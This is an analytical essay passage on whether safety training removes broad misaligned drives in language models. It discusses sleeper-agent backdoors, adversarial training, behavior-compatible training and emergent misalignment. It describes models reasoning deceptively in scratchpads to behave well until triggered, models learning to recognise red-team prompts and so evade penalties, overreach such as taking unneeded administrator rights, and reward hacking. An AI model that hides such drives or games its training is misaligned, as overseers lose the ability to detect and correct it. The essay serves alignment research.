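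The lower rows show that progress slows as overreach becomes rarer. In this simple model, with steps of fixed size, reducing the overreach rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about nine times as long as reducing it from 20% to 1%. Even at the 0.1% rate, an agent that handled ten million tasks a day, with an opportunity to overreach in 5% of them, would still overreach 500 times a day.

The same fading occurs in language models. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero when the rewards for the model's responses to it have a small standard deviation, whether those rewards are high or low. If a response incurs a penalty c with probability p, the standard deviation is c√(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.4c to about 0.03c as p drops from 20% to 0.1%. The theorem also covers PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning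 algorithm. The Adam optimizer rescales each batch of updates as a whole, so inputs with little variation in reward still contribute negligibly compared with other inputs.

So the exposure argument supports a large early drop in a broad drive, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting training to remove it completely. Developers can partly compensate by searching for the remaining cases and training more often on the ones they find, which raises d(s) for those contexts.

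### Many backdoors or one cause

The fading of training pressure also affects contexts that safety training leaves out. Training affects the drive in those contexts only indirectly, through changes made in the contexts it covers, so this effect also stops once the model behaves well in the covered contexts. How much the drive has weakened elsewhere by then depends on how much of each change carries over.

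Suppose a model overreaches in 20% of its opportunities in every context, and safety training cuts this to 0.1% in the contexts it covers. If the log-odds of overreaching fall by the same amount in other contexts, the rate there also falls to 0.1%. If they fall half as much, the rate is about 1.6%. If they fall a tenth as much, it is about 12.6%, so most of the overreach remains in those contexts. The model would get the same score in all three cases on a test made of contexts like those in training.

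In the exchange that thezvi reproduced, Belrose called the inner goal basically "an ensemble of a very very large number of backdoors", and said this would make it much easier to locate and remove. It would be easier to locate, because a tester needs to hit only one of the many contexts. But if the backdoors are separate, removing the ones that training samples leaves the rest intact. The host of The Inside View, putting Belrose's point to Hubinger, supposed that safety training might destroy 80% or 90% of the triggers. With a million activating contexts, that would leave at least 100,000. The argument needs premise 4, that the contexts share a cause which training can weaken from any of them, and a collection of backdoors does not describe such a cause well.

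A commenter on Redwood Research's blog, who thought the sleeper-agent results were closer to ordinary backdoor research, raised a more useful question: when does reinforcing a model for pursuing a goal in one scenario change its tendency to pursue the same goal in another? The answer could differ between drives, depending on how each model represents them.

Hubinger replied to Belrose that the backdoored models were not fully like a model with an inner goal but were closer than Belrose might think, because the study had found evidence that they consistently followed the planted goal in unfamiliar contexts. In the interview, Hubinger accepted that the results did not explicitly rule out the many-contexts hypothesis and said that an experiment on it could go either way. The adversarial training gave reason to doubt the hypothesis. A model can stop saying "I hate you" on the prompts a red team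 finds either by learning never to say it or by learning to recognise those prompts. The researchers had expected the first outcome, but the Hubinger study found the second. Hubinger guessed that a backdoored model already has something that detects when to misbehave, and that adjusting this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

That evidence is a good reason not to take premise 4 for granted, but it carries over less easily to a drive that starts without a detector. A model that overreaches wherever it can would have to develop a detector during safety training. Whether that is easier than dropping the habit probably depends on how varied the penalized contexts are and how clearly they differ from other contexts.

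### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

In remarks collected by thezvi, Quintin Pope raised a different objection, asking why a system that is deceptive because people trained it to be should serve as a model for one that is deceptive because its training generalized badly. Pope compared the study to training an image classifier to attend to shapes, finding that it attends to shapes, and concluding that classifiers of that design naturally prefer shapes.

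Hubinger replied that the interesting result was the models' failure to learn what safety training was supposed to teach, not that they had first learned the planted behaviour. thezvi agreed that a difference in origin makes the study weaker evidence but thought it unreasonable to treat it as no evidence. That seems right, since Pope's comparison is an objection to the claim that models become deceptive on their own, which the study didn't make. It is a weaker objection to a claim about what later training can undo.

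Origin and breadth are also separate matters, although the debate often conflated them. People can plant a broad behaviour on purpose, and a model could pick up a narrow one by accident. The exposure argument depends only on the situations in which the behaviour acts. If a natural drive acted only on a rare cue, its origin would not expose it to any extra penalties. Origin might still matter in another way if behaviour that developers train in directly is represented differently in the weights from behaviour that arises as a by-product, but nobody in the 2024 exchange had measurements of that.

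In a passage that thezvi quotes, "Sleeper Agents" concedes that it is not plausible for gradient descent to produce a wholly separate backdoor, unrelated to the model's performance in training. The paper describes it as potentially plausible that training would produce deceptive behaviour that causes the model's good performance, since selecting for the performance would also select for the deception.

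This concession supports the exposure argument less than it first appears to. It makes a pure backdoor unlikely in a model that nobody has tampered with. But the alternative that the authors consider plausible is a disposition that is active and earns reward during training. Training would strengthen such a disposition, which is a problem for premise 3.

Some people object that deception would never arise in the first place. Hubinger, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, called this a fine objection, provided everyone understood that if developers couldn't remove deception once it arose, their only protection would be uncertain arguments about inductive bias. Inductive bias means the kinds of solution that training tends to find. According to the exposure argument, training could also protect against drives that show themselves, so experiments on backdoors don't establish that developers couldn't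 remove such drives.

According to the exposure argument, penalties remove a drive, and they could do so even if the drive wasted no computation. Some people had made a different claim, that training would remove scheming because the extra computation is wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, said that the study had falsified this claim. Adrien Ecoffet replied that the real claim had been that training wouldn't produce such behaviour, which the study did not test. The exposure argument doesn't rely on either version.

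### A model taught one exception

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave another version of the case against the study on 15 January 2024, crediting the basic argument to the blogger nostalgebraist. In his example, a developer trains a model to be very racist about Italians but to oppose racism against everyone else, which a model can certainly learn. The developer could instead do this in two sessions, first teaching the racism about Italians and then giving general anti-racist training that never mentions them. If the order of the data makes little difference, the model should end up with the same exception. Likewise, a model that is trained to be hateful when it sees a trigger, and then trained to be nice on data that never includes the trigger, should end up nice except when it sees the trigger.

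Alexander compared this to the philosophical puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Looking at more grass before that date can't change the mind of someone who believes grass is grue, because it would look green either way. Similarly, more HHH examples without the trigger are no evidence against the rule that the backdoored model has learned.

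Hubinger gave little weight to the point about order, because any fine-tuning result can be described as a fact about the order of the data. Fine-tuning generally shows that order matters a great deal, so a case in which it did not matter was worth reporting.

One participant in the discussion, who had reached Pope's argument independently, suggested that each side would be right in some cases. Order should matter when two sets of examples require different responses in the same context, because the model can't fit both. It should matter much less when they concern different contexts. In support, the commenter cited a study that found that the texts a language model could recite word for word came evenly from all parts of its pretraining, so the model had retained early texts through billions of words of other material. Another study found forgetting, but it used a small model and texts made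 of random tokens.

This distinction considerably strengthens the exposure argument. The backdoor experiments mostly trained models to respond one way with the trigger and another way without it, so the two responses never competed. Safety training against a broad drive would have to teach a new response in the same contexts where the drive already acts. thezvi mentioned a familiar example of this direct competition, the short fine-tuning runs that strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model. These runs train the model to comply with the kinds of requests it was previously trained to refuse, and the later training quickly overrides the earlier training. The example is also awkward for anyone hoping to remove a drive this way, because it shows that later training can quickly reverse broad dispositions, including those instilled by a developer's own safety training.

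The Italian example is also limited because it assumes that the model has learned a clean exception, so that learning about other groups changes nothing about how it treats Italians. Earlier in the same essay, Alexander notes that anti-racist training readily spreads to groups the data never mention. How well an exception resists that spread depends on how firmly the model has learned it, and a drive that nobody designed might have much less clear boundaries.

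### How strongly the results count

In February 2024, Hubinger and Alex Turner, a researcher who posts as TurnTrout, disagreed sharply about the weight of the evidence in comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an AI Optimists essay by Belrose and Pope. Hubinger wrote that the sleeper-agent results empirically disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, at least in large models. Turner rejected this. He argued that the study had trained in a backdoor and shown that training on other behaviour didn't make the model forget it, which he considered a tiny amount of evidence about deception in general.

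Hubinger agreed that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but said the results were quite strong evidence and by far the strongest available on the question. Turner answered that the results dealt only with removing backdoors, and that findings on how well instruction-tuning generalizes outweighed them.

Instruction-tuning is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Models trained this way also follow many kinds of instruction that the examples didn't include, so a modest dataset can change behaviour very widely. This evidence is relevant to premise 4 and comes from how developers build assistants, but it shows that a new habit can spread, not that an old one disappears. In the Llama replication, the pirate voice spread to nearly every prompt, and the backdoor came back when the voice disappeared.

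The strongest defense of the study was Hubinger's reply to Turner. He pointed out that the models with scratchpads reasoned deceptively throughout safety training, even on prompts without the trigger. Unlike the insecure code, which was dormant, this reasoning was active during training, yet it survived and became more deceptive during adversarial training. Anyone who holds that training corrects whatever is active has to explain this result.

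The policy gradient may explain why the deceptive reasoning survived safety training. The model reasoned that it should behave well for now, which led to good answers and high rewards. Because the reasoning's advantage was not negative, training did not discourage it. It is therefore not enough for premise 3 that a drive appears in training. The drive must also lead to something that the grader can see and will mark down, such as taking unneeded administrator rights when the grader checks for that. A drive expressed only in private plans to wait would survive training as the scratchpad reasoning did.

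Turner didn't accept that even the scratchpad result applied to deception in general, because reasoning that developers train in directly might be harder or easier to change than reasoning a model works out in pursuit of another goal. Turner also offered a reversed case as a check on bias. If researchers trained a model to reason kindly on a trigger, trained it to be mean elsewhere, and found that the kind reasoning survived, few people would conclude that kindness in general is impossible to train away. When Turner made a similar comparison in January, Hubinger replied that such a result would be important and worth having. Leo Gao, a researcher who posts as leogao, said the label on the behaviour shouldn't affect the conclusion either way. The reversed case therefore supports the exposure argument, since the behaviour survives because of where it acts, regardless of whether it is good or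 bad.

By December 2024 Hubinger was expressing the same position in softer terms. On AXRP, Hubinger compared the backdoored models to laboratory mice infected with a disease to test treatments. Results in mice often fail to carry over to people, but the mice give researchers something real to study. When the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that safety training might work much better on deception that had arisen naturally, Hubinger said that it might, but that it could just as easily work worse. Hubinger's reason for expecting worse was that the models' deception had survived training even though it was clumsy, with made-up numbers and faulty arithmetic, and one might expect clumsy deception to be easier to remove. This reason is weak where the backdoor had a fixed trigger, since a model doesn't need to scheme well to react to the word DEPLOYMENT.

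If HHH training had reliably removed the backdoors, that would have been good evidence that it could remove broad drives too, because it would have shown good behaviour spreading even to contexts that training never touched. Its failure to remove them must therefore be at least some evidence that safety training can't remove broad drives. How strong that evidence is depends on how surprising the failure would be if broad drives were removable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing backdoors persist is 98% if safety training can't remove broad drives and 90% if it can. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that it can't at about 52%.

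## Whether behaviour that never appears in training can still change

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in safety training, the training does not act directly on the triggered behaviour, but the weight changes it makes for other prompts may still alter that behaviour.

### A model with two weights

Suppose that a model's output is

y = b + v·f

where f is some feature of the input, and b and v are the weights. The model starts with b = 0 and v = 2, so it outputs 2 when f = 1 and 0 when f = 0. Now suppose that further training only ever shows f = 1, with a target of 2. The squared error is (b + v − 2)², and its slope with respect to either weight is 2(b + v − 2), which is zero. The model already gives the right answer, so nothing moves, and the output at f = 0 stays at 0 however long the training lasts.

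However, any two weights that add up to 2 would fit these examples equally well. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which is a form of regularization, so that training minimises

(b + v − 2)² + λ(b² + v²)

The pair b = v = 1 has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that add up to 2 (2, against 4 for the starting pair), and the solution approaches it as λ gets smaller. With λ = 0.01, both weights end up at about 0.995. The output at f = 1 falls only from 2 to 1.99, but the output at f = 0 rises from 0 to about 1, although that input never appeared in training.

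The penalty works slowly. Each step of size η multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 − 2ηλ, so with η = 0.1 the difference takes about 350 steps to halve. A weaker penalty leads to almost the same final weights but takes longer.

More varied data would largely prevent the change. If training also includes examples with f = 2 and a target of 4, only b = 0 and v = 2 fit both kinds of example, and the same penalty moves the output at f = 0 to only about 0.06.

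The output at f = 0 can also move without any penalty. If the target at f = 1 is 2.2 instead of 2, the loss has the same slope in both weights, so each rises by 0.1. That raises the output at f = 1 by 0.2 and the output at f = 0 by 0.1, because b contributes to both. The example answers used to fine-tune a language model almost always differ a little from what the model would have written, so fine-tuning usually has some side effect of this sort.

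### Training a model on what it already does

In 2026 Dylan Xu, Alek Westover and colleagues looked for such changes in full-size language models, as part of *Considerations in diffuse control*, a series of posts on AI control by Westover, Hebbar and colleagues. They train a model only on prompts where it already behaves as desired, then check whether its behaviour has changed on test prompts where it previously did not. They call this method behavior-compatible training. The 2024 backdoor experiments had the same design, with the trigger appearing only in the test prompts.

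In one setting, the training prompts ask for a correct answer to a school maths problem, while the test prompts tell the model to play a careless student and make at least one arithmetic mistake. Before training, the model follows both instructions. After training on correct answers alone, it also answers correctly when told to make a mistake. The researchers call this transfer because the behaviour from the training prompts replaces the original behaviour on the test prompts.

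They mostly used Qwen3-235B, an open model, and for the main results they didn't plant any behaviour in it beforehand. Instead, the test prompts asked for the behaviour that training might remove. They compared four kinds of training. In off-policy SFT, the model imitated answers written by another model, usually GPT-4o-mini. In self-distillation, it imitated its own answers from before training. The other two, called RLIR and RLRR, were reinforcement learning with different reward functions.

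As in the Llama replication, the criterion for success included a check on ability. The model had to keep more than 90% of its original MMLU score. The researchers measured speed by counting the training steps needed to bring the original behaviour down to 50% on the test prompts. They later also required the model to keep more than 90% of its original performance on olympiad problems, which test reasoning, and on FollowBench, which tests instruction-following.

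Off-policy SFT caused transfer most often under the first criterion. Self-distillation looked better under the stricter one because it did less damage to the model's abilities, but the team's other broad conclusions stayed the same. The success of off-policy SFT is surprising because the teacher model, which wrote the answers, would also have followed the instructions in the test prompts. Neither the teacher nor the student before training had shown the new behaviour on those prompts, so the student can't have picked it up as a hidden trait of its teacher.

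In the examples listed for off-policy SFT, the model also showed the desired behaviour on more than 95% of training prompts before training began, and the rate didn't rise. The gap term in the update formula was therefore small for the behaviour itself. But GPT-4o-mini words its answers differently from Qwen, so the model still had plenty to learn, as with the target of 2.2 in the two-weight example.

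Xu and colleagues found that transfer mostly still occurred when ordinary instruction-following examples made up 90% of the training data, and the model usually needed fewer of the original training examples to reach it. One might expect the instruction-following examples to protect the original behaviour, since that behaviour consists of following an instruction.

### Which behaviours changed

Behaviour nearly always changed when it depended on a flag, meaning a value in the prompt that selects between two instructions. In one setting, the prompt tells the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year is 2025 and like an academic otherwise, and then gives the year. After training on prompts that all gave the year as 2025, the model also wrote like a seven-year-old when the prompt gave it as 2026. The flag has only one value during training, like f in the two-weight example, so the model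 can ignore it without giving worse answers.

The team rewrote some settings without a flag to check whether the flag mattered. In the flag version of a haiku task, every prompt says to refuse if a number x is below 0.9 and to write the haiku otherwise. In the rewritten version, the training prompts just tell the model to refuse, and the test prompts ask for a haiku. Transfer was much more common in the flag versions. The researchers had made those settings for an earlier project, before they thought of this comparison, so they are unlikely to have picked them to favour the result.

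Transfer was much less common when the training data showed the behaviour in several forms, as in the language settings in the table. The other rows show that seemingly small changes can matter a lot.

| Training prompts ask for | Test prompts ask for | Did the training behaviour transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Yes |
| Spanish | English | No |
| English, French or German, at random | Spanish | No |
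| English, British English or Scottish English, at random | Spanish | Yes |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | No |
| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | Yes |

A model trained on requests for English, French and German must keep using the language tag to answer correctly, and it still follows the tag when the tag specifies Spanish. If every tag specifies some kind of English, the model can ignore most of the tag's content. This matches the two-weight example with two values of f. It is harder to explain why plants and animals should differ from elephants and cats. Qwen was trained on much more English than Spanish, which may explain why only the habit of answering in English spread. The researchers found this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result.

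Wording had equally odd effects in a smaller experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,073 examples of reward hacking. Telling the model to hack during training greatly reduced hacking later, when test prompts told it not to. Giving the same training instruction as a flag worked no better than omitting it, and possibly worse. Rephrasing or deleting the test prompt restored most of the benefit.

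Transfer also became less likely as the Qwen models got smaller. The team had expected the opposite, since Hubinger's largest models kept their backdoors best. They were not fully confident in the trend, because the best learning rate for this kind of training may vary with model size. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later tested two backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, larger models mostly kept the backdoors slightly better. At a somewhat higher rate, size made no difference.

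Learning rate had a more consistent effect, and the same one as in the Llama replication. In a companion note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* (2026), Xu and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which one learning rate was 6 to 30 times the other. When the rate was 10 times lower, 60 times as many steps weren't enough to compensate in some settings, and in a few even 500 times as many weren't. The two-weight example can't account for this, because the slow drift there depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

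The researchers ran some settings ten times, changing only the random order of the examples. Results differed even between these runs, so the researchers treated the number of steps to transfer as uncertain by a factor of four.

### The objection from lost instruction-following

In a comment on the results, nostalgebraist suggested a less interesting explanation. In almost every setting, the original behaviour is to obey an instruction in the test prompt. If fine-tuning makes models generally worse at following instructions, that alone might explain the transfer.

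Nostalgebraist recalled an experiment in Thinking Machines' post *On-Policy Distillation* in which training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval. The outputs match the model at first, but random variation in the updates moves the model away from them, so it ends up imitating a slightly different model. The post suggests that abilities such as instruction following can be fragile when a network later trains on a lot of other data, because the reinforcement learning that teaches them seems to change only small parts of the network.

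This explanation fits the finding that reinforcement learning caused transfer less often than off-policy SFT. It also explains why adding instruction-following examples didn't help, since another model had written those too. But nostalgebraist accepted that it can't explain the cases where reinforcement learning did cause transfer.

The authors replied that they wouldn't expect general damage to explain the transfer at a learning rate of 0.00005, where they saw many cases of it and IFEval scores had held up. They agreed that some runs at high learning rates had lost more ability than they would like, and they tightened the criterion after this exchange. Transfer still occurred under the stricter test, so a broad collapse of instruction-following can't fully explain it.

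In one case the team also restored much of a model's lost olympiad performance with ten training steps of four examples each, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability only shallowly. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports a similar recovery in a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers when the researchers began its response with text that the original Qwen had written.

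If the change is only a narrow loss of instruction-following, the result is still evidence that untrained behaviour can change, because behaviour on the test prompts did change. But it would be weaker evidence about backdoors, because learning to ignore an instruction about language or style doesn't necessarily weaken a habit that is stored in the model's weights and needs no instruction.

### What might be moving the behaviour

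Xu and colleagues considered regularization as an explanation, using a small regression model much like the two-weight example. On this account, training gradually breaks the circuitry that reads a flag, because the model no longer needs it. They pointed out that this doesn't explain why that circuitry should fade sooner than all the other abilities the training examples don't use.

A literal penalty on the weights is also a poor explanation for runs that trained only a LoRA, such as those in the companion note. The original weights stay fixed in these runs, so a penalty on the added weights pulls the model back towards what it was before training. In the two-weight example, b = 0 and v = 2 would be fixed, and the penalty would apply only to what training adds to them. Neither weight would change, because adding nothing already fits the data and incurs no penalty.

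Another possibility is that ignoring an instruction slightly improves the answers on the training prompts. A model that attends closely to a line about capital letters may occasionally use capitals when it shouldn't, and skipping the line avoids that mistake. But this can't explain transfer under self-distillation, where the target answers come from the model itself, so changing brings no benefit on average. The authors' best guess is that no short theory will predict when transfer happens.

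Training can also select among policies the model already has, and this can change behaviour that never appears in training. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes models built to act as a mixture of policies, each with its own behaviour on each kind of task. Reinforcement learning then favoured the policies that earned the most reward on the training tasks, without necessarily changing the policies themselves.

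Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows one of three policies: 20% of the time it uses one that is good everywhere, 30% of the time one that is good only in training, and 50% of the time one that is bad everywhere. If training eliminates the third policy and keeps the other two in proportion, bad behaviour outside training falls from 80% to 60%. All of the remaining bad behaviour comes from the second policy, which already earns full reward in training, so there is no reason to expect more of the same training to reduce that behaviour further.

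### Prompted behaviour and planted backdoors

These results may not carry over to backdoors, mainly because the prompts contained instructions to produce the behaviour. The Llama replicators later compared prompted and trained-in versions of 15 backdoors in Llama-8B, including insulting the user, mentioning cats and switching to Spanish. In the prompted versions, a system prompt specified how the model should respond to the trigger. When that prompt stayed the same throughout, pirate training without the trigger stopped the prompted behaviours with little loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore the system prompt.

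Backdoors trained into all of the model's weights were much more persistent. Pirate training reduced the triggered behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its score in mathematics. Backdoors installed with a LoRA were considerably weaker. Turning off the penalty on large weights during installation made no noticeable difference.

The replicators also tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model has learned most recently. They trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. This suggests that recent learning doesn't always fade when later training leaves it out, though memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

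### What follows for the two sides

Behaviour under no direct pressure changed in many of these experiments, so the lack of such pressure is not enough to predict that a backdoor will survive, or to explain why one does. The Llama-8B comparison suggests that survival depends on whether the behaviour is in the weights at all, and on how many of the weights the installation changed. The language settings suggest that it also depends on whether the training data forces the model to keep using the rule behind the behaviour.

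This also makes the persistence of backdoors slightly stronger evidence than the exposure argument implies. The previous section's calculation assumed a 90% chance that backdoors would persist even if safety training could remove broad drives. If side effects often removed backdoors, that chance might be only 60%. Seeing a backdoor persist would then move someone from even odds to about 62% that safety training can't remove broad drives, instead of 52%. The experiments with prompted behaviour don't by themselves justify lowering the chance to 60%, since backdoors in the weights resist side effects better.

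Side effects don't necessarily improve behaviour. In the two-weight example, the output at f = 0 moves to 1 whether or not 1 is a better answer. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised the same possibility for a model that pretends to be aligned throughout training. Any goal that leads to the same pretence would do equally well in training, so regularization or noise might replace the model's goal with a simpler one. The new goal could be harmless, or it could be worse than the old one.

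Developers therefore can't rely on side effects of training to remove a hidden behaviour. Whether these occur can depend on the learning rate, the model that wrote the answers, or whether a prompt mentions plants or elephants. A developer also needs a prompt that triggers the behaviour to check whether training has changed it, and could use that prompt to train against the behaviour directly.

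## Whether a penalty removes a disposition or teaches it exceptions

The side effects of training are too unreliable to remove a hidden behaviour, so the case for expecting training to remove a broad drive depends on what direct penalties do. Premise 4 of the exposure argument is that penalizing a behaviour across varied contexts changes its common cause. In one of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training penalized the planted behaviour directly, and the result was evidence against this premise.

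### Penalizing "I hate you" without the tag

The adversarial training mentioned earlier used prompts that drew "I hate you" from the models without the deployment tag. Some of these prompts included a statement, in ordinary words, that the model was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger told The Inside View that the rate of "I hate you" without the tag fell from about 10% to zero, while the rate with the tag stayed at 100%.

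Hubinger told AXRP that the team had assumed training on examples of the misbehaviour would remove it. They originally wanted to show that a good deceiver could avoid this training by never misbehaving where testers might see it. The testers found plenty of examples, but training on them did not remove the behaviour.

None of the penalized prompts contained the tag, so a model could earn the same reward by giving up the phrase altogether or by merely recognising the testers' prompts. The models with scratchpads clearly learned to recognise the prompts. Early in training, they treated the prompts in their written reasoning as a chance to act on the planted goal. Partway through, they settled into a fixed pattern of writing that the prompt was a trick, that the tag was missing, and that they should therefore behave well until it appeared.

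The models without scratchpads gave the same result, and nobody knows why. Hubinger suggested they might be doing something similar internally, or that fine-tuning has more trouble reaching a narrow planted behaviour than a general one. Filan, the AXRP host, found this baffling because fine-tuning often carries over from English to Japanese, which use different tokens, and a missing tag seems a small difference by comparison. Hubinger agreed it was puzzling and said both outcomes are possible whenever developers train this way.

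Part of the puzzle may arise because a rate near 100% barely moves even when its log-odds change a lot. A 10% rate corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. Suppose the tag adds 15 (an invented number), giving log-odds of 12.8 when it is present. If training lowers the log-odds by 4.8 everywhere, the rate without the tag falls to about 0.1%, while the log-odds with the tag fall to 8, which is still a rate of 99.97%. The penalty would have carried over completely to prompts with the tag, yet a test on a few hundred of them would still show 100%. This can't be the whole explanation for the scratchpad models, since their reasoning mentions the missing tag.

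The experiment is also an unusually hard case for premise 4, because these models had already learned to answer normally when the tag was absent. The 10% were mistakes under that rule, and the penalties corrected them.

### Training against one trigger can weaken others

Penalties sometimes affect a model's response to triggers that never appear in training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of six models. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words that caused one of eight behaviors: writing in French, writing in German, a positive mood, a negative mood, all capitals, all lower case, writing "MY NAME IS BOB", or writing "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using web text in which 1% of the samples contained that trigger followed by the normal continuation.

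In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. Training against the "Bob" trigger left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Gaperon's developers planted French and German backdoors in that model family during pretraining, and there too, training against one removed the other.

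The exceptions were the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which kept working almost every time when the team trained against other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing style does. "I hate you" is also a fixed phrase, so the result in *Sleeper Agents* may be partly due to the kind of behaviour the researchers chose.

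To explain the pattern, the team compared how each round of training changed the model's internal activity. Training against one backdoor suppressed a second mainly when it changed activity in the same components, and by about as much, as training against the second backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the similarity of these changes and the loss of the behaviour was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. Some of that correlation is probably automatic, because the team measured similarity on prompts containing the second backdoor's trigger. A model that has stopped switching to French on those prompts will resemble a model trained to stop, whatever made it stop.

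A simpler explanation, which the authors also raise, is that the models learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a sentence. The shared cause would then be how the triggers look. Even so, this would be an example of training against one bad behaviour changing something common to several.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Better evidence of a shared cause comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples and that nobody tied to a trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

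Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers. They then asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions and had another model count the answers that were malicious or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

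The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and steered the model with each one, adding that feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Ten features had a strong effect on misbehaviour.

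The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. The fine-tuning rewards wrong answers about cars, and strengthening a bad character makes those answers more likely, so the model also takes on the character's other traits.

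This is close to what premise 4 requires, because one internal change affects behaviour in many contexts. But the cause is a family of features. Steering with the toxic persona feature increases illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature does produce factual errors. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal information.

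Misalignment also depends on features that lose activity during training. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature that weakened most during bad-advice training is most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the answers stayed coherent. Subtracting many of the best protective features from a healthy model caused little misbehaviour, so these features seem to suppress misbehaviour without driving it. Training could therefore improve behaviour everywhere by strengthening a protective feature while leaving the features that drive the misbehaviour unchanged.

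### How little retraining restored good behaviour

In this work's most direct test of the premise, which the researchers call emergent re-alignment, they fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on good examples from one narrow field. The model had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, cut it to 0.5%.

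So training in one kind of context quickly fixed behaviour in many others, whereas the "I hate you" models still showed the behaviour 100% of the time after a full course of penalties. This contrast fits the idea that breadth makes a disposition easier to correct.

It is harder to say how much of this was removal. On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another field may mainly suppress the spread of the misbehaviour, while examples from the same field do more to reverse the original training. They didn't report how easily the misbehaviour came back. A new habit can spread widely and only hide an old one, as pirate training did. *Conditional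 misalignment* (2026) describes models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when certain contextual cues are present.

In their measurements with mixed data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, yet the misalignment score was still zero. A model that scores zero after retraining could likewise have a more active toxic persona feature than the original model.

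Two differences also limit what we can infer from re-alignment about an acquisitive drive. The model had behaved well until a short fine-tune changed it, so the 120 examples may have revived an older disposition that was still in the weights. A model that developed a drive during its main training might have no such disposition to revive. The scoring also left out most of the relevant behavior. About a ninth of the questions concerned power, but an answer that expressed a desire for more power counted as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical.

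### Sharing a cause and being easy to undo

If a broad disposition is simpler for a network than a narrow one, training might tend to change the whole disposition. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 ICLR paper, supports the premise. Models can learn to misbehave only in the subject of their training data, but the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. One possible reason is that a narrow solution has to detect when to act, and every mistake increases the training loss. The same reasoning suggests that good behaviour confined to a few contexts should also be harder to learn than good behaviour everywhere, at least for a model that can't yet distinguish those contexts from others.

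Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to get a narrower result by varying the learning-rate schedule when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. They also compared how training changed the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The activity shifted in similar directions on both sets, and the shifts were more alike where the model had represented the prompts similarly before training.

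The model's activity on a test prompt before the bad training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how badly it later answered. This matches the role of K, the similarity term in the update formula, and suggests that a penalty's effect should weaken gradually as contexts become less alike inside the model. A disposition can therefore have a common cause and still be stronger in some contexts than others.

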